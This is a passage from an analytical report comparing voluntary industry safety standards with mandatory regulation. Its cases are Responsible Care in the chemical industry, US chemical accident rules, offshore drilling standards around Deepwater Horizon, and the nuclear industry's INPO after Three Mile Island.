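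They also found that firms with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to join. This complicates the argument about non-joiners, which assumes that careless firms stay outside. A dirty firm had good reasons to join a program that expelled nobody. Membership made it look like its cleaner rivals, and after an accident it could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice.

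A program with real penalties might attract different members. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarizes his study with Nash of four trade-association programs and more than 4,000 chemical, textile and paper firms. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. Lenox and Nash suggest that expulsions explain the difference, because the programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. This is only a reasonable guess, since the study compared just four programs.

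The chemical distributors' association shows why some programs can expel members. According to Nash, it ended three firms' memberships in 1995, and later nine more for refusing an outside inspection. Distributors accepted the inspections because Responsible Care obliged the manufacturers who supplied them to check how they handled chemicals, and one recognized inspection was less trouble than a separate one from each supplier. Manufacturers could stop dealing with a careless distributor, so the distributors' code had commercial pressure behind it that the manufacturers' own code lacked.

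Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, and whatever leads them to join may also affect how much they pollute. The most careful study of emissions, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt with this partly by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the program gives a better estimate of how membership affects emissions.

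The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with what it would otherwise have been. Emissions across the sample were falling by 4% a year, so joining offset about four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the method. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, put the increase at 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and found no clear average effect in others. None of these results support the claim that the program reduces pollution.

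Responsible Care did better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began.

### Members' accidents

The same two economists got a much more favorable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that caused at least one death or three hospital admissions.

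Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But the firms that joined may have had more dangerous plants to begin with. To allow for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that the Clean Air Act already required some firms to cut certain air pollutants. The program's pollution code cost these firms little extra, so they were more likely to join. The equipment for cutting those pollutants has little to do with preventing explosions. On this basis, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

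That number is probably too high. It implies that without the program members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other firms. The same method gives 6.70 for process accidents and breaches of the codes alone, which is impossible because these are only some of the accidents counted in the 4.31. The estimates barely reach a lenient standard of statistical significance, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. A simpler comparison between members' plants and similar non-members' plants gives 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That would be a fall of roughly 30%, which is more plausible and still worthwhile.

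The same program could make plants both safer and dirtier because companies had more to gain from preventing explosions than from cutting emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own property, at an average cost of about $26 million in the figures Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use, and raises its insurance and legal bills. Much of what prevents explosions costs little, because it consists of managers paying attention and correcting mistakes. Cutting emissions often means rebuilding a process, and it mostly benefits the neighbors. Having to sign a yearly safety report and face other chief executives at regional meetings might well lead a chief executive to notice hazards that the company already had good reason to fix, which is the kind of prompting that Massengill needed in 1937.

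This result fits poorly with the threshold claim. The voluntary standard seems to have worked for industrial accidents, which have higher potency than routine pollution. Its success depended on whether the firm itself bore the harm. However, nearly all the accidents in the data were small and there was no second Bhopal, so the study can't show whether the program made a disaster on that scale less likely.

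All these studies compare members with non-members, so they would miss any benefit that spread to the whole industry, and there probably was some. Nash cites interviews at 16 mid-sized firms, all of which had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, whether or not those carriers belonged to any industry programme.

### Compulsory certification from 2005

Critics blamed the poor results on the lack of outside checks, and the association eventually accepted such checks. Its spokesman responded to King and Lenox that the association had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. King later wrote that a federal report had credited his research with helping the program achieve its promise (Tuck School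 of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

The data do not show that third-party certification made Responsible Care more effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other firms before and after the programme introduced certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, however, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

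In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues had also looked for a benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010, and didn't find one. Early members may have made the easy improvements in the first few years, or other firms may have caught up. Certification was also a limited remedy, because auditors examined a firm's management system, which could be orderly even if the firm's goals were very modest.

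### The laws of 1986, 1992 and 1996

The association started a voluntary program on emergency planning in 1985. In August of that year, a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, before Responsible Care existed. The law made plants tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they stored, and publish their yearly toxic releases. Without it, nobody could have checked what Responsible Care achieved. The law may also explain why non-members improved so much, since they too had to publish figures their neighbors could read.

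Rules on preventing accidents took longer. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, began requiring plants with dangerous processes to analyze what could go wrong with them. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a similar rule to protect the public, requiring plants that held more than a set amount of certain chemicals to prepare accident-prevention plans and make them available. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the sections describing what an accident could do outside the plant, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

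These laws resembled Responsible Care. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) group the 1996 rule with the voluntary program because both work by changing how a firm manages itself. But the laws also bound firms that had not joined the program, which makes their effect harder to measure because there is no group of exempt firms for comparison.

| Rule | Main requirement | Position in late 2026 |
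|---|---|---|
| 1986 reporting law | Disclose stored chemicals and toxic releases | In force, with forms updated in June 2026 |
| 1992 OSHA rule | Analyze and control dangerous processes | In force |
| 1996 EPA rule | Prepare accident-prevention plans | In force |
| 2007 security rules | Protect high-risk plants against attack | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| 2017 additions to the EPA rule | Outside audits and study of safer methods | Withdrawn in 2019, restored in 2024, under threat again |
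| 2024 spill rule | Plan for the worst chemical spill into water | Deadline moved from 2027 to 2030 |

The three oldest rules have outlived most people's memory of Bhopal. The newer ones have fared much worse.

### West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. One federal agency later called the fire arson, but the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, could not determine the cause. Whatever the cause, the company had stored an explosive fertilizer in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers.

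This is the clearest example so far of how a firm's assets limit what it can pay for the harm it causes. The company had $1 million of liability insurance, and the explosion did roughly $230 million of damage. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of the explosion by one in a thousand would have been worth about $230,000 a year to everyone affected. It would have saved the insurer about $1,000 a year, and the company would have saved only a thousandth of its own uninsured losses each year.

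Several mandatory rules already applied to the plant, though not all of them covered its ammonium nitrate. It had told Texas officials under the 1986 law that it held 270 tons of the chemical. The security rules also required it to tell the Department of Homeland Security, but it hadn't, and the department did not know the plant existed. The accident-prevention plan it had filed with the EPA covered its ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate, because ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list. OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985. A law, like a voluntary programme, can therefore miss some companies if officials never find them.

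Congress passed no new accident-prevention law after the 2013 fertilizer explosion in West, Texas. The Boston Marathon bombing two days earlier had taken much of the public's attention, and most of the country had little reason to think about fertilizer storage. Texas passed a law on storing ammonium nitrate in 2015, and the fertilizer industry started a voluntary inspection program. President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, which led the EPA to amend its 1996 rule on preventing chemical accidents.

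### A rule that four administrations have rewritten

The EPA published its amendments in January 2017, a week before Obama left office. They required some plants to study safer production methods, hire outside auditors in certain circumstances, and practice for emergencies with local responders. They did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated chemicals, so even full compliance would have done little to reduce the danger from a stockpile like the one in West, Texas.

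Most of the new duties were due to begin in 2021 or 2022, so almost none, Mondaq notes, had taken effect when the Trump administration withdrew them in December 2019. The Biden administration restored many of them in 2024, with a deadline of May 2027 for most. In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed to remove them again. The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts this as the fourth proposed change in ten years. Under the proposal, only new processes would need a study of safer methods, and the EPA would either abolish the outside audits or keep them only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years. The EPA planned to issue the final rule in late 2026. More than 13 years after West, no plant has had to comply with the audit requirement.

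The rules changed when the party in the White House changed, and fading memory of accidents explains the changes poorly. The 2019 withdrawal appeared three weeks after explosions at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, had forced tens of thousands of people from their homes, and the 2024 restoration came 11 years after the West explosion. Long compliance periods made the rules easy to reverse, because an incoming administration could cancel a duty before any company had spent much money on it. By contrast, companies had been subject to the 1990s rules for decades, and the 2026 proposal would realign the EPA's requirements with OSHA's 1992 rule rather than abolish both.

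The EPA also has an argument on the merits. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) reports EPA figures showing that reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, under rules much like the old ones. The disappointing results of certification under Responsible Care are also a reason to doubt that outside audits do much good, although an audit after an accident may be more thorough than a routine one. But a fall in ordinary accidents is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one, and that risk was the reason for regulating chemical plants after Bhopal.

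Plans for large spills have taken even longer. Congress called for them in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, but the EPA did not issue a rule for chemicals other than oil until 2024. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), the EPA postponed the deadline for these plans in October 2026 by three years, to 2030, which is 40 years after Congress called for them.

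### The security rules that expired

The security rules ended differently. Congress authorized them in 2006, when it feared that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal from one. About 3,200 high-risk plants had to submit security plans, accept federal inspections and have their staff checked against a list of suspected terrorists. But Congress had made the program temporary, so it had to keep renewing it.

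In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program again. The Senate tried to pass the extension without a formal vote, which requires every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The program lapsed on July 28, whereas a permanent law would have stayed in force despite his objection. Two years later Congress still had not revived the program. The American Chemistry Council had lobbied to keep the rules, as the big antitoxin makers had once lobbied for regulation of their own industry. With almost the whole House and the main trade association in favor, neither forgetfulness nor industry resistance is a likely explanation for the lapse.

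The Department of Homeland Security could then only offer plants advice and voluntary inspections. The mandatory standard had disappeared, but a voluntary one remained for members of the American Chemistry Council, who still had to follow the security code their association had adopted in 2002. That code had never applied to companies like West Fertilizer.

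## Offshore drilling standards before and after Deepwater Horizon

The American offshore oil industry published a voluntary safety code in 1993, a few years after the chemical producers did. The federal regulator had been considering a mandatory rule but put it aside to give the code a chance. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the regulator made the same code compulsory. The case should therefore show what legal force adds to a standard, although other rules changed at the same time.

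### A rule postponed for sixteen years

In 1989 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated drilling in federal waters, commissioned a review of its inspections. The reviewers found that inspectors were doing what the law required, but that a company could comply with the regulations without being safe. MMS's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (1994), a notice to the industry, describes the agency's response. An internal task force recommended requiring every operator to have an approved safety management program, and MMS published an outline of one in July 1991. Many commenters urged it to wait for a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association.

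MMS waited and helped draft the standard, which API published in May 1993 as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). The next year MMS said it would track how many operators adopted RP 75 over two years and then decide whether to write a rule. One option was to require safety programs only in deep water or the Arctic, "where operational demands are greater". This would have made the threshold claim policy, but MMS did not adopt it for safety management.

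The two-year period ended up lasting sixteen years. MMS asked for views on a rule again in 2006, and in June 2009 it proposed making four parts of RP 75 compulsory. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) reports that API opposed this too. API argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that companies could adapt voluntary programs to their own needs, and that a detailed written plan would not improve performance. Most other commenters also wanted the program to stay voluntary. Some pointed out that MMS itself had judged the voluntary approach to be working well as recently as 2003.

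### What RP 75 asked for and who followed it

RP 75 recommended that each operator set up a management system with 13 parts. The operator was supposed to analyze the hazards of each facility, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment, plan for emergencies and investigate accidents. Before changing equipment or procedures, it was supposed to work out what new hazards the change might create, a practice called management of change. It was also supposed to audit the whole system. Like the codes of Responsible Care, RP 75 left engineering decisions, such as how to cement a well, to the company.

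*Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the text of the eventual rule from BOEMRE (as MMS was renamed after the blowout), reports that operators with 98% of production in federal waters said they had a safety program in 1998. By 2006, the operators who said so had only about 60% of production. In 2009, 54% of operators had a program, and some of those programs left out parts of RP 75.

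The fall from 98% to 60% suggests that oil companies, like British drug companies under Dunlop, cooperated mainly while they expected a law. By 2006 the deadline had passed ten years earlier, and a rule must have seemed much less likely. However, the figures are not very reliable. Companies reported their own data, and BOEMRE also states that every operator with a high level of activity had a program by 2010, which is hard to reconcile with 60% of production four years earlier. Some large companies may not have answered the later survey.

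If BOEMRE was right about the large operators, those that did not join were mostly small. The agency estimated that a small operator with no program in place would spend $147,000 to set one up and $80,000 a year to run it. Many companies thought the agency's estimates were much too low.

### Deeper wells under the same standard

While RP 75 stayed voluntary, the industry moved into deeper water. The Gulf of Mexico had 15 production platforms in more than 500 feet of water in 1990 and 73 in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). Deepwater wells often tap reservoirs at high pressure, so a blowout can release far more oil than one at a depleted well near the coast. A deepwater blowout is also harder to stop, because the wellhead may be a mile underwater.

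MMS did respond to this in one respect by requiring, from 1995, a detailed plan for any system that would produce oil or gas in deep water. The operator had to explain the risks and the barriers against them. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) reports that MMS and its successors approved 1,271 of these plans by 2013, for 410 projects, with one death and no significant spills. That is a good record for a mandatory review of an activity that can cause mass harm. But the plans dealt with production, and the well that blew out in 2010 had not started producing.

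Drilling companies and officials relied heavily on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead meant to seal the well in an emergency. The National Academies call this trust misplaced, since various reports had documented the device's weaknesses. Companies in the Gulf also lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009, or nearly six times a year. None of these accidents caused a major spill, so they seem to have reassured people more than they worried them. Weaver's law review article on the regulator quotes the Interior Department's acting inspector general as saying that the 2010 blowout had challenged 40 years of belief that drilling was safe under the existing rules.

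### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig were temporarily sealing BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. The blowout preventer failed to seal it. Eleven people died and 17 were seriously injured. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped over almost three months, nearly 19 times as much as the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989. That was also about 200 times as much as all the spills reported in American federal waters in the other years from 2009 to 2021, which totaled about 24,000 barrels. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP was able to pay, so a lack of assets does not explain its carelessness.

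BP also seems to have had a voluntary safety program. It had overtaken Shell as the leading company in the Gulf, so it must have been among the high-activity operators, all of which had safety programs according to BOEMRE. Its drilling record there was reportedly excellent. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the presidential commission on the disaster, describes a company that had become good at preventing slips and falls but had not paid the same attention to explosions. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a badly maintained pipeline leaked 212,000 gallons of oil onto the Alaskan tundra.

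BP's contractors also made serious mistakes. Halliburton supplied a cement mixture that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Transocean, which ran the rig, had commissioned a safety survey of the crew a month before the blowout. The surveyors rated the rig as fairly strong on many aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting a danger. The commission found that managers and crew made several decisions that saved time and money without fully understanding the risks.

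MMS had mandatory drilling rules, but they covered little about how to cement a well or test the cement, and nothing about the pressure test that should have shown whether the Macondo well was sealed. Making RP 75 compulsory in 1994 would not have filled these gaps, much as the drug bills before 1937 might not have stopped the elixir. A mandate might have helped indirectly if officials had used it to check how BP handled late changes to its plans, but BP already had procedures on paper.

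### API's two roles

The commission concluded that API could not be a reliable source of drilling safety standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. API regularly resisted rules that would raise its members' costs, including the safety management rule and a rule on reporting accidents. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards increasingly represented the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department often copied API standards into its regulations, so weaknesses in the standards could carry over into federal rules.

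The officials' comments are testimony rather than a systematic comparison of API's standards with the best practice at the time. But they are plausible because a trade association has to satisfy its slower members, a difficulty Responsible Care also had.

The regulator, MMS, had conflicting roles too, because it both policed safety and collected the government's revenue from oil leases. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission thought collecting this revenue gave MMS a reason to promote drilling. MMS also lacked staff with enough expertise in deepwater wells.

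### The rule of October 2010

BOEMRE issued the safety management rule on October 15, 2010, less than six months after the explosion. The 2009 proposal had covered four parts of RP 75: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. The final rule adopted all 13 parts. Operators had a year to comply, and the agency could fine them or, in serious cases, bar them from operating. BOEMRE also issued a companion rule that tightened requirements for blowout preventers, well casing and cementing, which had more to do with the failures at Macondo.

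The agency could act this fast because it already had a draft, had finished taking public comments and had the legal power to make rules without going to Congress. Reforms that required Congress to act, such as stronger protection for offshore workers who report dangers, had not happened by 2023.

In 2013 the regulator, by then called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), added four requirements about workers, including authority for anyone on a rig to stop dangerous work and a way for employees to report unsafe conditions. BSEE also barred operators from using their own staff for the compulsory audits. Methods had varied so much in the first round of audits that BSEE could not tell how well many of the programs worked.

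The mandate clearly led more operators to adopt safety programs. In late 2013 BSEE cited 12 operators for failing to comply and ordered five of them to halt operations, which no trade association could have done. A review of 52 audits from the third round, which ended in 2019, found that every operator had a program. But about half of the deficiencies the auditors found were failures to put written policies into practice, and most were in the same few areas as in the previous round, including hazards analysis and maintenance. Deepwater operators averaged 5 deficiencies, compared with 11 for operators in shallower water. The mandate therefore worked well for companies that had no program, but the company that operated the Macondo well already had one before the blowout.

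API kept much of its influence. The commission had wanted a new industry safety body separate from API. API instead created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units, with power over who sits on the center's board. Since 2015, BSEE has required every auditor to be accredited by the center. The National Academies defend the arrangement because the center belongs to API's technical side rather than its lobbying side and has made the audits more consistent. Delimatsis and colleagues are more skeptical, having found that the rules do not require auditors to be independent of the operators they audit and that BSEE's known penalties were mostly for late or missing documents.

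### What has changed since

| Reform | Introduced | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety management | 2010, expanded in 2013 | Still in force |
| Separate agencies for safety and leasing | 2011 | New combined agency in 2026 |
| Stricter well control rule | 2016 | Loosened in 2019, partly tightened in 2023, minor changes proposed in 2026 |
| Outside check that production safety equipment can withstand extreme conditions | 2016 | Removed in 2018 |
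| Special rules for Arctic exploration | Obama administration | Proposal to loosen them in August 2026 |

The 2019 changes let operators ask for exceptions to the requirements for a fixed safety margin during drilling and continuous monitoring from shore. The National Academies thought the important reforms survived. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* notes reports that the regulator had granted 1,700 waivers before the revision, so the rule may already have been looser in practice than it looked. The February 2026 proposal mostly concerns how and when companies report and analyze equipment failures. BSEE (2026) says the proposal would not change the operating requirements for blowout preventers.

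The Arctic proposal and the reorganization could matter more. In 1994, MMS named the Arctic as a place that might need compulsory safety programs even if the rest of the industry did not. Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* that a new Marine Minerals Administration is taking over the duties of both the leasing agency and BSEE. This recombines two functions that the government separated after Macondo because it thought they conflicted.

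Safety management has probably lasted because the industry wrote the standard and the largest operators were already following it. But the law has not kept up with the standard, so companies that follow API's current advice do more than the law requires. API published a new edition of RP 75 in 2019, with more on managing risk, while the rule still referred to the 2004 edition. BSEE (2025) listed the update among its plans.

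### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

Britain had made safety management compulsory much earlier. On July 6, 1988, a gas leak on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government required operators to submit a "safety case" for each installation. According to Oil & Gas IQ, other countries widely adopted the idea, but the United States virtually ignored it.

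A safety case is the operator's written argument that its installation is safe enough. It identifies what could cause a major accident and explains how the operator will control each danger. At least 12 specialists may spend several months examining it. The regulator then "accepts" the case rather than approving it, so that responsibility stays with the operator. It later sends inspectors for several days at a time to check whether the operator is doing what it promised. American inspections usually last a day or less and focus on equipment.

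British operators must reduce risk until any further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a precaution would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, the American test for new safety technology would require it only if it cost less than that, while a British operator might have to pay somewhat more. The difference is smaller in practice because British regulators normally accept recognized good practice, including industry standards, as sufficient.

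Norway had suffered its own disaster in 1980, when the Alexander Kielland rig capsized and killed 123 people. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that Norway and Canada adopted systems similar to Britain's, in which the government sets minimum standards and the company must show it can manage the risks of each facility. The commission recommended a similar system for the United States, and a senior Shell executive spoke in favor of it. The Interior Department chose RP 75 instead. BSEE would have needed experts in many more fields to judge safety cases, and American regulators cannot change what counts as good practice without a long public process.

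A safety case does not guarantee that a company will follow it. In 2003 a corroded gas line burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded the platform with methane. The day was windy and the gas did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law and paid a $290,000 fine, very little for a company of its size.

### Whether accidents became rarer

From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is the best evidence for the European approach, but the gap could also reflect differences in equipment, contractors or working conditions, not just the safety case. Most offshore deaths also do not involve blowouts.

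The American figures since 2010 are hard to interpret. Deaths averaged about one a year from 2014 to 2018, then rose to six in both 2019 and 2020, though two of the deaths in 2020 were not work-related. Injury rates fell considerably, but BP's had also fallen before Macondo. Losses of well control are more relevant. Companies reported nine in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021, when the rate per hour worked was almost twice that of 2013. With so few events, a few more within a couple of months can reverse the trend. The recent counts also cannot be compared with the 79 accidents before 2010, because the two series differ where they overlap. For the year to September 2009, the commission's list has seven losses of well control and BSEE's table has three.

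Companies also don't report everything the law requires. Federal statisticians estimated that operators did not report about 35% of production safety valve failures in 2019 and 41% in 2020. Meanwhile, companies responsible for 92% of production had joined a voluntary program for sharing data on accidents and near misses. The National Academies concluded that it could not tell from the available data whether the risk of another major disaster had gone up or down.

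The evidence is clearer that companies could now stop a blowout sooner. In 2010 engineers had to work out how to cap a deepwater well while it was spilling. Two industry organizations have since built capping equipment, and an operator must have access to such equipment to get a drilling permit. The Macondo well released an average of about 57,000 barrels a day, so capping it after two weeks would have kept the spill to about 800,000 barrels. That would have cut the harm by more than four-fifths, but the spill would still have been three times the size of the Exxon Valdez's.

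## Nuclear operators' self-regulation after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended a drilling safety body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in mind. American electric utilities founded INPO in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants. A meltdown can make a whole district uninhabitable, yet regulators, executives and scholars widely regard INPO as a success. This makes it the strongest case against the simple claim that voluntary safety standards fail once a technology can cause enough harm.

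### The accident and the founding of INPO

On March 28, 1979, pumps that helped cool Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped working. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, describes the health effects as very minor.

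The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from the incident. Nuclear utilities had little contact with one another at the time, and people in the industry later described each as an island.

The accident frightened the public, partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days before. Support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, recommended strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

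Three Mile Island had a federal license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was inspecting it before the accident, so both mandatory rules and the industry's own practices failed.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual* gives the fullest description of INPO's methods, as they stood around 2010. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched how people worked as well as checking equipment. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim for bare compliance. It also matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies generally can't do.

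INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and only 10–15% got a 3 or 4. At a conference every November, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO then congratulated only the plants with a 1.

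INPO does not publish the grades or its inspection reports. It argues that plant workers would speak less frankly if outsiders could use what they said. It makes an exception for violations of federal rules. INPO first tells the utility to report the violation, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns of it. INPO describes this policy in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem.

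The grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers plant damage, decontamination and lost power, and charges lower premiums for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to convince NEIL that it had equally good oversight from another source, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011. Federal rules require plant owners to insure against on-site damage, so a utility that wants to keep its license has little freedom to leave INPO.

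### Why utilities agreed to it

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes INPO's success to the utilities' dependence on one another. After Three Mile Island, every utility could see that another company's accident might turn the public against all nuclear plants, including its own. The owner of a well-run plant therefore had a reason to send inspectors to badly run plants in other states.

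Nuclear operators had a financial incentive to prevent accidents because they could lose the plant in one. Their limited assets would otherwise have given them little reason to be careful, especially since the Price-Anderson Act capped what they owed the public. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, credits the partnership of government, insurers and power companies behind that act with making commercial nuclear power possible. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for about three months when the accident happened, and it never ran again. The possible harm to the public was still much larger than the owner's possible loss, but that loss was large enough to justify many precautions.

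A shared financial risk was not enough to make utilities inspect one another. In 1975 Congress required every reactor owner to contribute if another owner's accident cost more than its insurance covered. Trout points out that the utilities still did not create an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The 1975 arrangement required payment only after a disaster, and no one had yet seen one. Three Mile Island then made the danger vivid to the industry without killing anyone.

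A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out in court. Trout reports that the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. INPO's secrecy can also hide problems, because outsiders have to trust that the executives who meet in private are correcting a bad plant rather than protecting it.

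### Peach Bottom

The best test of whether INPO could discipline a member came at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recorded the history in a confidential letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. The letter became available because the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

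| Date | INPO's assessment | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Performance declining | The company wrote an improvement plan |
| December 1985 | Grade 5, the lowest | Managers reacted defensively |
| October 1986 | Grade 4 | The company reorganized its nuclear management |
| March 1987 | No new grade | The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 again | The chief executive objected that the company had just reorganized again |
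| January 1988 | Letter to the board blaming senior management | Austin resigned within weeks |

The NRC acted because of reports that operators were asleep on duty. When the company later interviewed staff, they described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep. The company told INPO that nearly all the control room operators had been accused of sleeping or not paying attention in the months before the shutdown.

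INPO had correctly identified the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown. It warned the chief executive about standards, supervision and the plant's culture in 1984, and about the operators' attitudes a year later. But peer pressure didn't work on executives who thought their critics were wrong, and the reactors kept running for about 15 months after INPO first gave the plant its lowest grade.

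The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attributed the shutdown order to an investigation that found inattentive operators and managers who had failed to correct them. Pate gave much the same reason in his letter. The record does not support the claim in *Changing Business as Usual* that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. The NRC had not acted quickly either. It had fined the plant three times in 1983 and 1984 for breaches caused by staff errors, with little effect.

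INPO had more influence after the reactors were shut down. It assembled a five-member industry panel to advise on the company's recovery plan. In the plan, the company blamed the operators, but Pate told the board's committee that the trouble began at headquarters and that nothing fundamental had changed there. The NRC did not accept the company's explanation either. According to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA, the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million by late January 1988, and Austin resigned on February 3. Several other executives eventually lost their jobs too.

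Trout says INPO orchestrated the firings by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO may have talked to the NRC privately, but the company itself sent the agency Pate's letter. By then the directors had strong reasons to listen to INPO, because they could not restart the reactors without the NRC's permission. INPO could explain what was wrong and discredit the people responsible, but the plant stopped only because of a federal order.

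### How much safer the plants became

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. In the 2020s, the typical plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output over a year. Emergency shutdowns are far less common than in the 1980s, although they rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

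The clean record is better evidence here than in most industries because there have been so many reactors, about 100 over some 46 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the country should have had about 11 such accidents since 1979, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 10,000. Either the insurers were much too pessimistic or the plants became much safer. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate than the government's estimate of once in 20,000 reactor-years, so it seems likely that the plants became safer.

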